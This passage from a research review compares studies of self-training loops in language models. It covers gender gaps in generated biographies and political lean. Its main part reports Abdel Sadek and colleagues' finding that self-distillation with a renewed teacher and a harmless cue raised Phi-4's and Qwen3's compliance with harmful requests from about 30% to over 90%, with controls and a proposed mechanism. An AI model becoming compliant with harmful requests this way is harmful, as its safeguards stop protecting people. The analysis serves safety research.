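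Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting partly reduces the problem. Their results support this only for continuations of human openings, where the final difference is just 1.5 points. For biographies written from examples, the restarted loop ended with a gap of 18.9 points, compared with 13.5 for the continued loop. The continued loop's gap may have shrunk because the model was losing the ability to do the task. Its MMLU score had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing among four options would achieve.

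In both restarted loops, more than half of the final increase had appeared after the first round of generated text. Later changes were small or irregular, so these loops show little sign of a bias that keeps compounding. Small differences between the loops are unreliable, because the researchers report one figure per setting with no margin of error and some gaps moved by more than four points between rounds.

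The single figure also does not show that existing gender gaps often grew, though not for every profession or in every round. In the continued loop with human openings, the model's advantage in recognising female nurses grew from 9 to 43 percentage points, and its advantage in recognising male attorneys grew from 21 to 49. For interior designers, the advantage for women rose from 30 points to 49 by the fourth round but ended at 21.

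### A loop that turned refusals into compliance

Most of these results concern a trait that the researchers had implanted or a tendency that the loop strengthened. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a case of self-distillation with a renewed teacher in which the initially less common behaviour became dominant.

Researchers trained Phi-4 and Qwen3, each with 14 billion parameters, on 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused. The teacher's extra context was a fixed, harmless cue, such as a word of praise or an irrelevant remark. After training, they tested the models on 440 other harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Phi-4's compliance rate rose from 26% to 94%, and Qwen3's from 31% to 97%.

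The models had refused most of these requests at the start, so neither plain copying nor a majority vote on behaviour would explain the rise. The cue must therefore have pushed the models in a direction that could not be predicted from which behaviour was more common.

The increases were largest when the teacher wrote the training text. When the student wrote it, praise raised compliance to between 47% and 57%, and the irrelevant remark raised it to 73% for Qwen3. These figures are also peaks, because the researchers chose the point in training with the highest combined misalignment score on validation questions, after excluding models that produced broken text more than 5% of the time. With enough further training, the models started to repeat themselves or echo the cue.

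Several controls narrow down the cause:

- A cue that told the model not to help did not increase compliance.
- The harmless cues did not make the original model more compliant when the researchers simply added them to its prompt. In some cases it refused more often.
- Fine-tuning the original model on the teacher's first answers slightly reduced compliance.
- A teacher frozen at the original model did not increase compliance either.

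The last two controls suggest that the failure occurs only in a loop where the teacher changes. However, the run with a frozen teacher also trained on the same 20 answers throughout, so it does not separate the effect of renewing the teacher from the effect of writing new answers each round.

The researchers also replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user, played by another model that was told to accept refusals and stay positive. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. Praise for harmful answers may have caused part of this rise. In the version where feedback followed each answer, the simulated user had to praise whatever the model wrote, so it would also have praised harmful answers once they began to appear. This praise cannot explain the first harmful answers, and the explanation does not apply to the fixed cues.

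Adding harmless questions gave little protection. When half of the 20 training requests were harmless and chosen at random, compliance rose to 48–98%, depending on the model and the version of the method. When three quarters were harmless, it rose to 72–90% in three of the four cases and fell to 14% in the other. Random harmless questions alone did not raise compliance in early tests, although some other harmless prompts did.

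Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, compliance increased more in larger models, rising by 64 percentage points in the largest and falling slightly in the smallest. Smaller models started with higher compliance, which left less room for an increase, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that larger models respond more strongly to information in their prompts. A harmless cue would then shift the teacher's probabilities further from the student's.

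A suggested explanation is that the cue causes a small shift, which accumulates because each updated student becomes the next teacher. The trained models differed from the originals mainly in the first few tokens of their answers. Earlier research found that safety training also acts mainly on those tokens, so changing how an answer begins can be enough to turn a refusal into compliance.

Such a shift could escape notice. Adding 0.038 to the log-odds of compliance at each of 100 updates would take a model from 26% to 94%, but a single update would raise it only to 26.7%, far too little to see when testing the cue on the original model. With a frozen teacher, the student's target would include the same small shift at every update, so the student would stop changing once it matched that target.

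This does not explain why the shifts favoured compliance, especially for cues that initially made the model refuse more often. One possible explanation is that refusals depend on a narrow set of standard openings. A cue that spreads probability to other openings would then make refusals less likely, even if it were unrelated to the request, while an instruction not to help would concentrate probability on the standard openings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their own account an initial hypothesis and have not established which properties of a cue matter.

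The result also limits the deterrent that Roe and colleagues describe. At the reported peaks, the models' scores in school mathematics and instruction following had not fallen, so a developer who checked only general abilities would have found nothing wrong. The models did eventually lose coherence, but only after they had become compliant.

### Comparing the four studies by loop

The studies measured different things, so the sizes of their effects are not comparable. The table shows how the loops differ:

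| Loop | Start of each round | What gives training a direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, fine-tuning and documents | Mostly the original model | Nothing beyond copying | Traits mostly held steady or faded |
| Roe and colleagues, continued DPO | Latest model | Latest model's answers preferred to the original's | Two of four traits grew strongly |
| Roe and colleagues, restarted DPO | Original model | Same preference | Almost no growth |
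| Ze Wang and colleagues | Latest model | Most likely continuation | Right-leaning share rose from 46.8% to a peak of 67.6% |
| Proskurina and colleagues, continued | Latest model | Temperature of 0.9 | Gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 or ended at 13.5 |
| Proskurina and colleagues, restarted | Earlier model | Temperature of 0.9 | Gap rose from 13.2 to 17.9 or 18.9 |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, renewed teacher | Latest model | Copy with a harmless cue | Compliance rose from 26% to 94% and from 31% to 97% |
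| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, frozen teacher | Latest student | Original model with the same cue | No increase |

Continuing from the latest weights does not always make a trait grow. Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they ran the document experiment as a continued loop. Hopelessness grew about as often in restarted fine-tuning as in continued fine-tuning. Traits can also grow despite restarting, as happened with the biographies.

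The strongest growth came from loops that combined continued training with a consistent push. In continued DPO, the push came from preferring the latest model to the original. In self-distillation, it came from the cue, and the renewed teacher passed it on to later rounds. Both effects nearly disappeared when the researchers fixed part of the loop. However, the restarted DPO loop fixed both the starting weights and the reference model, and the frozen-teacher run fixed both the teacher and the answers, so neither comparison isolates one cause. Fixing only one of the two in either loop might not keep the trait stable.
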